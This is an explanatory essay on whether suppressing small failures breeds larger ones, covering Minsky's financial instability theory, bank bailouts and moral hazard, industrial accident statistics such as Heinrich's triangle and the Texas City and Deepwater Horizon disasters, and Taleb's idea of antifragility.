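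Each of these loans looks reasonable to a lender who has seen the earlier ones repaid. Minsky described bankers both as skeptics who examine businessmen's hopeful projections and as merchants who profit by inventing new kinds of debt. In a long calm, a skeptical banker loses customers to less skeptical rivals and has no defaults to justify his caution.

Now suppose interest rates rise to 7%. When the second buyer refinances, his interest rises to $70,000, so he becomes a Ponzi borrower. The third buyer's interest rises to about $101,000 and she has to sell, along with everyone else in her position. If the price falls back to $1.25 million, her lender loses $190,000. If it falls to $1 million, the second buyer owes as much as his building is worth and nobody will refinance him. The cautious buyer can still pay, although interest and principal would take all her rent in the first year.

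Minsky's example of a trigger was a central bank tightening credit to fight inflation. But he thought the instability comes from inside the economy and does not need an outside shock. He held that an economy is stable under some kinds of financing and unstable under others, and that long prosperity moves it from the stable kinds to the unstable ones.

Debt that borrowers cannot repay from income is a stored hazard. A few early defaults would have cleared some of it and made lenders more careful. However, Minsky did not conclude that governments should let crises run their course. He believed governments had made the economy much less vulnerable to a collapse like that of 1929–33, partly because public deficits support profits when private investment falls. In his simplified model, total profits equal investment plus the government deficit. If investment falls from 100 to 60 while the deficit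 rises from 0 to 30, profits fall only to 90. He thought the drawback was a tendency towards inflation.

### The volatility paradox

Many banks decide how much to borrow by measuring risk, which lets them borrow more after a calm period. Suppose a bank wants enough capital, meaning its owners' money, to lose only half of it in a bad year. If it expects to lose 5% of its assets in a bad year, it needs $10 of capital for every $100 of assets. After a long calm, its analysts lower their estimate to 2.5%, so the bank cuts its capital to $5 for every $100. If it then loses 5%, it has no capital left.

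A smaller loss can also do a lot of harm. If the bank with $10 of capital loses $2, it has $8 of capital and $98 of assets, and it must sell $18 of assets to restore its old ratio of ten to one. If the bank with $5 of capital loses the same $2, it must sell $38 of assets to get back to twenty to one. When many banks sell at once, prices fall, which causes more losses and more sales.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov, in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, modeled this process with two groups of people. Experts borrow to buy capital goods, which they use more productively than households do. In normal times, experts can absorb a loss by paying themselves less. After a series of losses, they have to sell capital goods to households, who will only buy at a lower price, so the experts lose still more.

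The model therefore has risk from outside, such as chance changes in how productive the capital is, and risk that the experts create by selling. When outside risk falls, experts borrow more and keep thinner buffers. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the result the "volatility paradox", because the risk inside the system does not disappear as the outside risk does:

| Outside risk | Highest internal risk | Share of time in crisis |
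|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.16% |
| 5% | 6.69% | 6.80% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.35% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.14% |

The name makes the result sound worse than it is. Cutting outside risk from 10% to 1% reduces the time spent in crisis, when experts have sold some of their capital, by about three-quarters. Cutting it further, to 0.1%, hardly changes the total time in crisis, because crises are shorter but start much sooner after a normal period. In this example, calm is mostly good for the economy but cannot eliminate crises.

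The model's treatment of insurance comes closer to the idea that suppressing small accidents can backfire. If experts can insure one another against their individual losses, fewer of them fail alone. Lending to them becomes safer and borrowing becomes cheaper, so they borrow more, and a loss that hits all of them at once does more damage. Brunnermeier and Sannikov suggest that bundling home loans into securities can have this effect.

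Mendo (2020), in *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox*, added panics to a similar model. A panic can bring down financial institutions only if a mass sale of their assets would not raise enough to repay their debts. If assets now worth $100 would fetch $75 in such a sale, an institution that owes $70 is safe and one that owes $80 is not. Calmer conditions lead institutions to borrow more and also raise the current price of their assets, so the price would fall further in a panic. In this model, exposure to panics grows while the economy's ordinary ups and downs stay the same or shrink, which makes them a misleading measure of safety.

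### Calm markets before banking crises

These models show only that calm could lead to crises. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) looked for this pattern in stock prices from 60 countries over up to 211 years, together with data on 259 banking crises. For each year, they measured volatility, or how much monthly returns varied, and compared it with a trend calculated only from earlier years.

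Danielsson and colleagues found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not, once they accounted for conditions such as inflation and public debt. The chance of a crisis starting in a given year was 1.01 percentage points higher for each percentage point that volatility had averaged below its trend over the previous five years. The average chance was 2.89% a year, so that is an increase of about a third, to 3.9%. Danielsson and colleagues describe the 1.01-point difference as a "1.01% increase", but their estimates are in percentage points.

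This is a large effect, but low volatility is still a weak warning sign, since about 25 of every 26 years with a 3.9% chance of a new crisis would pass without one. *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) nevertheless recommends low volatility as an early warning, because high volatility usually appears when a crisis has already begun. Given one year in which a crisis started and one in which none did, a forecast from low volatility alone gives the crisis year the higher risk about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

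They also found some of the steps Minsky described. Lending grew unusually fast after calm periods in 37 countries with data since the 1960s. Financial institutions also borrowed more relative to their capital, although this estimate comes from only 118 observations.

The pattern does not hold between 1800 and 1913, when low volatility had no significant link with crises. Few people owned shares then, and most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different incentives to take risks than a modern bank's shareholders do.

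More importantly for the argument about suppression, Danielsson and colleagues measured calm in markets, not government efforts to produce it. Calm can come from good luck, from the same optimism that makes people lend too much, or from strict rules. From 1949 to 1972, governments regulated finance heavily and restricted investment across borders. Volatility fell markedly, and there were no banking crises in the sample during those years. The restrictions may have had drawbacks, but the long calm did not lead to crises while they were in place.

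Countries that had been through a crisis in the previous five years were less likely to enter a new one. Bankers may have learned caution from the losses, which would fit the argument that people learn from failures. The crisis may also have closed the weakest banks, or governments may have tightened their rules afterwards.

### Bailouts and moral hazard

A rescue adds moral hazard to any effect calm has by itself. Suppose a bank can make a loan that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million, for an average loss of $1 million. If the bank has only $5 million of capital, its owners can lose only $5 million, so on average they gain $2.5 million. If the loan fails, the other $7 million of the loss falls on the bank's creditors, such as depositors, or on whoever has guaranteed them. Creditors who expect to bear that loss will demand higher interest or move their money elsewhere,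 but those who expect a rescue have little reason to do either.

This effect is hard to measure because banks that receive bailouts are already in trouble. To get around this, Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used differences in regional politics in Germany, which affected a bank's chance of rescue but not, they argue, its risk in any other way. Their data covered all capital injections and distressed exits among German banks from 1995 to 2006. When a bank's expected chance of a bailout rose by two standard deviations, a move from fairly low to fairly high, its chance of official distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%.

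Distress therefore became about 42% more likely. By the break-even test, the higher expectation of rescue reduces total losses only if it also cuts the average cost of a distressed bank by more than 30%, since 6.6 is about 70% of 9.4. A rescue could easily save that much if it stops a run from spreading to other banks, but probably not if the bank is small and nobody else depends on it.

Guarantees can also affect banks that do not have them. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, examined more than 5,000 banks in 30 developed countries in 2003, using credit ratings to estimate how likely each was to get outside support. Banks took more risk when their competitors had strong guarantees. A guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply and offer customers better terms, which cuts its rivals' profits. The rivals then have less to lose if they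 fail, so they have more reason to take risks.

Gropp and colleagues found no evidence that guarantees made the protected banks themselves riskier, except for publicly owned ones. This seems to conflict with the German result, but both are possible in theory. A guarantee gives creditors less reason to watch a bank, which can increase risk, but it also makes the bank more profitable, so its owners have more to lose if it fails. Which effect is stronger can differ between countries. The study covers a single year, and it treats private banks without a rating as having no chance of rescue, which may hide some of the effect.

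The American rescue of 2008–09 allowed a more direct comparison, because some banks applied for government capital and did not get it. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared approved banks with similar banks that the government turned down. The approved banks did not lend significantly more, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also moved money from safe investments such as Treasury bonds into riskier securities.

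These banks looked safer by their ratio of capital to assets, which rose by 13.6% relative to the banks without approval, but their estimated default risk rose by 21.4%. They had mostly swapped safer assets for riskier ones within the same regulatory class, which the capital ratio did not reflect.

Some banks won approval but never took the money, and their risk rose by a similar amount. This suggests that banks responded more to the sign that the government would protect them than to the cash or the conditions attached to it. The group was small. *Aftermath of Bank Bailouts*, strategy+business' summary of an earlier draft, puts it at 51 banks, compared with 286 that took the money. Duchin and Sosyura also acknowledge that the government may have chosen banks that were about to become riskier anyway. They tried to correct for this by matching similar banks and using political connections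 that affected approval, and still found the increase in risk.

### Bank panics and the cost of letting banks fail

A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 and has $10 in cash and loans that will eventually repay $105. If it had to sell the loans in a day, it might get only $70 for them. It would then have $80 to pay out, and the last depositors in the queue would get nothing. Each depositor therefore wants to withdraw before the others, even if she knows the loans are good. Deposit insurance removes this reason to withdraw early.

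The United States had major banking panics in 1873, 1893 and 1907, and about 9,000 of its banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Other reforms and the economic recovery helped, and many of the weakest banks had already closed. But the country then went decades without a general run on its banks, which is hard to explain without insurance. That long gap makes it less likely that insurance only delayed panics and made them larger.

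Deposit insurance has also had expensive failures. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans, were insolvent but kept attracting insured deposits. Their owners had almost nothing left to lose, and some made reckless property loans. Closing these institutions cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Regulators had let the associations stay open with little or no capital, so the trouble came from insurance combined with lax supervision.

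Research across countries is similarly mixed. Gropp and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deposit insurance makes banking systems less stable, but also a study in which explicit insurance reduced banks' risk-taking. An explicit promise to protect small depositors can make it more believable that the government will not protect anyone else.

The early 1930s are the strongest evidence against letting banks fail freely. As banks closed, depositors lost savings, and sound businesses lost the lenders who knew them. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later blamed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for much of the Depression's severity because it let the money supply shrink by about a third. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, when about one worker in four was unemployed.

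In September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The next day, a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. Lehman's failure led to much larger rescues within days, as the government bailed out the insurer AIG and guaranteed money market funds.

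However, Lehman's failure is an imperfect test of a policy without bailouts. The financial crisis had started a year earlier, and the Federal Reserve had helped rescue another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008. Lehman's creditors may have lent to it because they expected a similar rescue. If so, the earlier rescue made the later failure more damaging. This supports the argument about moral hazard, but it also means a government cannot safely withdraw protection in the middle of a panic.

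Bank runs may also cause fewer sound banks to fail than the textbook example suggests. In *Failing Banks*, a study of American banks from 1863 to 2024, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner find that failures usually followed mounting losses and weakening finances, and that runs rarely brought down healthy banks, even before deposit insurance. Stopping a run therefore often means protecting people who lent to a weak bank. It can still be worthwhile if closing many weak banks suddenly would do more harm than closing them one at a time.

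### Whether crises purge bad investment

Some economists and officials in the early 1930s thought crises were useful because bankruptcies freed money and workers that easy credit had drawn into unprofitable projects. Herbert Hoover, then US president, recalled in his memoirs that his Treasury Secretary, Andrew Mellon, wanted to liquidate labour, stocks, farmers and real estate to "purge the rottenness out of the system". Hoover wrote that he had rejected the advice. His account dates from two decades later and may exaggerate Mellon's position.

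One company's failure clears its own bad debts, much as a mild fire clears a forest floor, but widespread failures can make everyone else's debts harder to repay. Suppose a farmer owes $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year, so her debt is twice her income. In a crisis she pays off $10,000, but so many people are selling that prices and her income fall by a quarter, to $37,500. She now owes $90,000, which is 2.4 times her income. The economist Irving Fisher described this process, debt deflation, in 1933, and Minsky built on his account.

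A banking crisis also does not separate bad investments from good ones. A well-run company that needs a loan to pay its staff may go out of business because its bank has closed, while a badly run company with cash survives. In the early 1930s, Friedrich Hayek was one of the economists who saw some benefit in a short period of deflation, but he gave up that view in the 1970s.

The argument for liquidation is stronger for individual companies in a working banking system. In Japan in the 1990s, weak banks kept lending to companies that could not repay, because calling in the loans would have exposed the banks' own losses. These "zombie" companies held on to workers and customers, and healthy competitors invested less. Some weak European banks did the same during the debt crisis of the 2010s. Japan might have avoided much of this damage by making banks admit their losses earlier and giving them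 new capital, without letting the whole system collapse.

### Separating rescue from reward

A government can protect a bank's depositors by keeping the bank open, or selling it overnight, while the shareholders lose their investment and the managers lose their jobs. This should keep most of the benefit of a rescue and remove much of the reward for taking risks.

Some evidence suggests that how supervisors treat bank managers affects moral hazard. In *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, an earlier version of their German study, Dam and Koetter (2011) examined what supervisors did besides injecting capital. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, reduced moral hazard, and penalties did so to a lesser extent. Warnings had no such effect, apparently because they do not deter managers who expect to keep their jobs after a rescue.

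Capital rules make owners pay for more of their own mistakes. In the risky loan example, owners with $5 million of capital gained by making the loan. With $12 million or more, they would bear any loss in full, and they would turn the loan down because it loses $1 million on average. Extra capital also lets the bank absorb larger losses, so it may not need a rescue.

However, the rule has to track the real risk. The banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied raised their capital ratios but became riskier, and a regulator who looked only at the ratio would have missed this. Regulators can look beyond the ratio by using stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

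The timing of limits on borrowing also matters. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, a badly set capital requirement does little to limit borrowing in good times and then forces banks to sell assets in a downturn. They recommend making banks build up capital in good times and relaxing the requirement in bad ones. Mendo similarly finds that a fixed limit on leverage slows recovery from a deep recession, and that limiting debt relative to the economy's output works better.

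Such rules require politicians and regulators to be strict when danger seems remote, which is also when banks lobby hardest for relief. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for American banks with less than $250 billion in assets. In November 2025 regulators relaxed a leverage rule for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged low-risk business such as trading Treasury bonds. The 2025 change may be a sensible correction, but if a long calm leads regulators as well as bankers to underestimate risk, protection will be weakest just before a crisis.

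### The bank rescues of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion and requested about $100 billion more for the next day. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and Signature Bank two days later.

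The government protected every depositor at both banks, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. It removed the senior managers and did not protect shareholders. Large banks paid a special charge that covered most of the cost of protecting uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve also lent to other banks against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds would have sold for less.

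The rescue achieved its immediate purpose. Withdrawals slowed and no general banking crisis followed, although First Republic Bank failed in May. The rescue also treated owners and managers much more harshly than the 2008 rescue had, so it gave them less reason to gamble in future.

The argument since then has mainly been about large depositors. Critics say that businesses now expect the government to protect all deposits in any serious failure, so they have no reason to choose a safe bank. Depositors may have put little pressure on banks to be safe even before this. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors left their money there for months while its bonds lost value, then nearly all tried to withdraw it within two days, too late to give the managers a warning they could act on. In 2025 two US senators, one from each party, proposed insuring business payment accounts up to $10 million.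 This would replace a rescue that depositors expect with insurance that banks pay for in advance, but it would also extend the moral hazard to more money.

In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed both the bank's managers and its supervisors, who had noticed problems but not acted forcefully enough. It also said that looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective. Supervisors had warning signals well before the run, but not enough pressure to act on them. A series of small bank failures would have created that pressure, but it would have been expensive.

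Switzerland's rescue of Credit Suisse, also in March 2023, shows how hard it can be to decide who should bear the loss. The authorities arranged a takeover by UBS in which shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds that the bank had issued to absorb losses in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds was unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal. If investors cannot tell in advance who will pay for a failure, they have less reason to keep a bank safe.

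## Low accident counts in oil, construction and aviation

Managers, clients and regulators often treat a low injury rate as evidence that a site is safe, though most of the injuries counted are cuts, sprains and falls. A low rate is evidence about the risk of explosions only if explosions and sprains share causes. Bank capital ratios can mislead in a similar way. The American banks that received government capital in 2008 and 2009 raised their ratios while their loans became riskier.

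### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every death or major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He also thought that serious and minor accidents have similar causes. If so, a company that halves its minor injuries should also roughly halve its deaths. Cooper writes in *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries* that this model, known as Heinrich's triangle, has dominated the safety profession's thinking for almost 90 years.

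Minor accidents outnumber serious ones, although the ratio varies a lot, but the ratio alone doesn't show that they have the same causes. A refinery might have 290 minor injuries from slips and hand tools, 10 from leaks and fires, and one death from a fire. Those totals look like Heinrich's triangle, yet better gloves and floors could prevent most of the minor injuries without making a fatal fire any less likely. The triangle is more useful when the minor and serious accidents come from the same hazard. For example, a guard rail prevents falls that would only bruise a worker's knee as well as falls that would be fatal.

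British records fit the critics' view better than Heinrich's. Cooper found that reported minor injuries, those that kept people off work for more than three days, fell by about 66% between 1986 and 2018. Deaths and major injuries together stayed at about 24,000 a year, though they would have fallen to about 8,000 if their ratio to minor injuries had stayed constant. That ratio instead rose from 0.13 to 0.35, another example of the selection effect.

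These records have their own problems. In 2012 the regulator stopped counting absences of seven days or less, which removed about 29,000 minor cases within a year. It also found that employers had reported a quarter of the minor cases as less severe than they were. Cooper used totals instead of rates, so a growing workforce could have hidden some improvement in the accident rate. Deaths are a small part of the 24,000, so they could have fallen without changing the total much.

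### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of it escaped through a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks is a different task, which engineers call process safety. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the Board's finding that "most attention was focused on the injury rate" while process safety had serious deficiencies. The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating on sites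 with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the agency made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

The refinery did have warnings, however, including 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion and many releases of hazardous material. According to Claims Journal (2007), the Board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP's executives and directors either did not receive process safety audits or did not respond to them. The accidents should have put pressure on managers to correct the problems, but the measure they watched left out most of those accidents.

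Five years later, on 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reports that the blowout followed six years of supposedly incident-free and injury-free work. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. It also found that the rig's owner, Transocean, had not properly passed on the lessons of a similar near miss in the North Sea four months earlier.

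Senior managers were visiting the rig on the day of the blowout. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that they missed two chances to prevent it because they did not ask about the test or check whether more fluid was leaving the well than entering it. Dekker and Pitzer reply that such chances look much more obvious to someone who already knows about the blowout.

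Leveson, who worked on accident reports for both disasters, calls workplace safety and system safety "almost totally different fields" in *Safety III* (2020). A few more sprained ankles on the Deepwater Horizon would not have taught anyone about the cement in the well. The near miss in the North Sea was the small failure that people could have learned from, but no injury rate would have included it.

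### Finnish builders and American airlines

Dekker and Pitzer go further and cite two studies in which fewer small accidents went with more deaths. The first, Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), compared death rates in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 with the frequency of non-fatal accidents. Deaths tended to be more common when other accidents were rarer, but the link was statistically significant only in construction. Dekker and Pitzer report a correlation of −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and conclude that building sites with fewer incidents had higher death rates.

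But the study compared whole industries over time, so it provides little evidence about differences between sites. The death rate in construction also rose when less building was under way. A slump might have raised the death rate and reduced recorded minor accidents for separate reasons, for example if companies cut maintenance and workers became afraid to report a sprain.

Finland as a whole does not show the same pattern. In Statistics Finland's totals for all industries, accidents at work fell by 18% between 1976 and 1990, and deaths at work fell by 39%. From 1977 to 1991, the years Saloniemi and Oksanen studied, the correlation between the two yearly totals is close to zero. Saloniemi and Oksanen concluded that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes, which is a more modest conclusion than Dekker and Pitzer's.

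In the second study, the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die on each major US airline. They counted a crash that killed a fifth of the passengers as a fifth of a crash that killed everyone. They compared this chance with the airline's rate of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996. If anything, airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, the mildest events, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Barnett had already remarked in *Up Where We Belong?* (1997) that leaving out the minor events made the count a worse guide to death risk.

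There were too few crashes to support a stronger conclusion. The large established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang found that chance could explain the differences between them. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other large airlines in that decade, after being about a fifth of theirs in the previous one. If an airline's death risk over a few years is mostly luck, nothing will predict it well. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.63 to be statistically significant.

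Barnett and Wang concluded that counts of non-fatal events are useful for preventing the next one but do not measure a passenger's risk of death. Their data support this conclusion, but not Dekker and Pitzer's summary that passengers face more danger on airlines that report fewer incidents.

### Unreported accidents

Low counts can also come from poor reporting. Suppose two companies each have 100 minor injuries a year. The first encourages workers to report them and records 90. The second pays a bonus for a low injury rate and records 30. If workers at the second company also don't report faulty equipment, it may have more deaths than the first despite its lower recorded injury rate.

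There is some evidence that this happens. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found little research on the question, but the experts it consulted thought that drug tests after accidents and rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting. In American aviation, reported accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. More thorough reporting would explain the doubling without any increase in danger.

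Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the Finnish result. Finnish insurers record all accidents at work, which is rare internationally, according to Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024). Still, insurers cannot record injuries that nobody reports to them, and Saloniemi and Oksanen cautioned that social factors affect the figures for non-fatal accidents.

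Hiding an accident is worse than preventing it, because the worker is still hurt and managers lose the warning. Airlines try to keep pilots from hiding mistakes by letting them report in confidence.

### What a clean record rules out

Even an honest record of no accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. If each operation has the same probability p of an accident, independently of the others, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

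(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 operations without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1% per operation. If the risk were 1%, about one in 20 series of 300 operations would still have no accidents. The 1% limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of accident-free operations. The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

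American Airlines flew 7.2 million domestic flights between 1987 and 1996 without a passenger death. By the rule of three, this record rules out only a risk above about 1 in 2.4 million flights. The large airlines together averaged one fatal accident in 3 million flights, so the record did not prove that American was even as safe as average. Over the next three years or so, American had a fatal accident and USAir had none.

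Drilling provides far fewer operations to learn from. A rig with a 10% chance of a blowout each year has a better than even chance of going six years without one. The rule also holds only if conditions stay the same, so a clean record on easy wells is poor evidence about a difficult one. The same caution applies to clean test results for AI models.

Companies may rely so much on minor injury rates because such injuries happen often enough to produce a meaningful rate, whereas a single site may never have a major explosion. But even a precise minor injury rate does not measure the risk of an explosion.

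### When failures become too rare

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, thinks the safest systems have too few failures to learn from. In *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, he ranks activities by their risk of death, from Himalayan mountaineering to scheduled flights and nuclear power. At the safe end, he draws a limit near one in a million that no system has gone below.

He had explained why in 2001. In a fairly dangerous system, the same faults cause accidents repeatedly, so engineers can find and fix them. After that, the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events that are harmless on their own, and reports of single faults are little help in predicting the next one. Adding a rule after every incident can even do harm, because it makes work more rigid and gives operators less practice at recovering from small errors.

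Low accident counts also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure works. An airline system with 10 million flights a year and a risk of one accident per 10 million flights would average ten accidents a decade. A reform that halved the risk would lower the average to five. But even without the reform, there is about a 7% chance of five or fewer accidents in a decade, so one decade with that few would not prove that the reform worked.

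Aviation has since improved well beyond Amalberti's limit. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports Barnett's finding of one death per 33.1 million passenger boardings in the safest group of countries between 2008 and 2017. The risk had fallen by a factor of nearly three in a decade, and the pace of improvement had not slowed. Deaths per boarding are not quite the same as accidents per flight, but this decline is hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum accident rate. Airlines do have few accidents to learn from, but they can evidently learn from other things.

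Amalberti's argument also has little to do with Texas City. A refinery with 23 deaths in 30 years has plenty of failures to study.

### Zero-accident policies

The evidence so far shows that a low count of minor accidents can mislead people about the risk of large ones. To say that preventing minor accidents causes large ones is a much stronger claim. Dekker and Pitzer suggest two ways this might happen. Managers can grow overconfident, and investigating every cut finger can use up time that engineers need for more serious hazards. The second effect resembles the problem in highly optimized tolerance, where protecting against common shocks leaves fewer resources for protecting against rare ones.

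The most direct test comes from British construction, where many large companies have adopted "zero accident" policies. *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared serious accidents at companies with and without such a policy over four years. The policies seemed to raise the chance of a serious accident slightly, but the paper advised caution.

Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, compares nine companies that had a zero policy with 11 that didn't. The nine had four deaths and 214 major injuries, while the 11 had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Adjusted for turnover, that was about seven serious accidents per £1 billion of work for the companies with a zero policy and six for the others. These figures imply that the companies with a zero policy did about 58% of the work, so even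 if the policies made no difference, there was about an 11% chance that all four deaths would happen at those companies.

Sherratt and Dainty also sorted the companies by what their websites said. One safety director admitted that his company's zero policy was "a form of window dressing for clients". Neucom believes that three of the four deaths were at the contractor Laing O'Rourke, and argues that its zero policy existed mainly on paper. Moving that company to the group without zero policies would leave one death in the zero-policy group and three in the other, instead of four and none.

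Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. In the year to March 2024, 21 large British contractors with 195,746 workers had three deaths between them, according to Build UK, a trade body. At that rate, an average company in the group would have one death every seven years. Researchers would learn more by checking whether dangerous leaks, overloaded cranes or missing guard rails become more common at companies that have really reduced minor injuries. The British totals show no sign of this harm, since deaths and major injuries stayed level while minor injuries fell by two-thirds.

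Laing O'Rourke dropped its zero-accident policy in 2015 to concentrate on preventing deaths. In Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?*, the company's safety director, John Green, argued that major accidents tend to follow days without accidents. But a site with one minor injury a month has no accidents on 29 days in 30, so nearly all major accidents there would follow an accident-free day even if the two were unrelated.

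Construction Management reported that the construction union UCATT objected to the new policy because a small injury can cost a worker a lot of pay. The break-even test should include that loss, and preventing it is worthwhile even if doing so prevents no deaths. A refinery can keep its gloves and handrails and also count leaks, overdue inspections and relief valve openings, which are much better warnings of an explosion than small injuries are.

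## Antifragility and the case against suppressing political volatility

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks that long political calm is often dangerous and that countries with frequent small upheavals tend to be safer. A dictatorship that goes decades without a riot or a change of government can look safe, just as a refinery with a low injury rate can. Taleb bases his view on a mathematical argument about shocks. The mathematics is sound, but it counts against suppression only if the shocks a government prevents come back later, and there is little evidence that they do in politics.

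### Fragile, robust and antifragile

In a 2011 essay for Edge, Taleb imagined a parcel stamped "please mishandle". Rough handling damages a fragile parcel and makes no difference to a robust one, but it would improve this one. Taleb coined the word antifragile for anything that, on average, gains from variability. Muscles, for example, grow after hard exercise, though too heavy a weight will tear them. Taleb likewise wrote that organisms benefit from stress only up to a point.

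What matters is how fast harm grows with the size of a shock. Taleb (2013), in *How Things Gain from Disorder*, used his own body as the example. A fall of ten metres would kill him, but ten falls of one metre would do nothing. If harm grows as the square of the shock, ten shocks of size 1 cost 10 in total, while one shock of size 10 costs 100. Harm of this kind is convex, meaning that each extra unit of shock does more damage than the one before. (Taleb calls fragile things concave, because he counts harm as a negative gain.)

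Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, argue that anything breakable that has lasted must be harmed disproportionately more by large shocks than by small ones. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot jump, a person would die within hours just from walking around and touching things. This pattern holds only up to the breaking point, because a smashed cup cannot break any further.

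Jensen's inequality is the general version of this arithmetic. When a curve bends upwards, variation in the input makes the average output higher than the output for an average input. Taleb's example is a game that pays the square of the number rolled on a die. The average roll is 3.5, whose square is 12.25, but the average payment is about 15.17 because high rolls raise the payment more than low rolls reduce it. The variation benefits whoever receives the payments at the expense of whoever makes them.

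### Whether suppressed shocks come back

Jensen's inequality is a reason to keep conditions steady for a fragile system. In another of Taleb's examples, a grandmother is better off spending two hours at 70°F than one hour at 0°F and one at 140°F, even though the average temperature is the same.

Taleb's argument against suppression also depends on the premise that preventing small shocks lets them build up into a large one. He asserted this directly in The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), saying that the more people try to compress small variations, the more they can cause a crash.

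Suppose the harm from a shock equals the square of its size, and a government suppresses ten shocks of size 1, which would have caused a total harm of 10. The harm is zero if none of the stress returns and 100 if all of it returns in a single shock. If a share s returns in a single shock, the harm is (10s)², which reaches 10 when s is about 0.32. Suppression therefore reduces total harm as long as less than about a third of the stress returns. With n suppressed shocks the threshold is 1/√n, so for 100 shocks it falls to a tenth.

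Stress can also fade. Suppose suppression adds one unit of stress a year, a fifth of the accumulated stress fades each year, and damage equals the square of the stress released. The accumulated stress then never exceeds 5 units, so its release does at most 25 units of damage. Tolerating one small shock a year would do 1 unit of damage a year, so suppression is the better policy if releases come more than 25 years apart. If nothing fades, a release after 25 years does 625 units of damage, compared with 25 from tolerating the small shocks.

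Some hazards do accumulate this way. Dead wood stays in a dry forest for years, and unpaid debt grows with interest. Strain builds up on an earthquake fault because the plates on either side keep moving. *Counterintuitive*, a commentary on Taleb's ideas, compares markets that central banks have calmed to a quiet fault. But small earthquakes do little to relieve a fault. A magnitude 6 earthquake releases about as much energy as 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4, and only about 100 of magnitude 4 occur for each magnitude 6. So a hazard can build up steadily even if small accidents release little of it.

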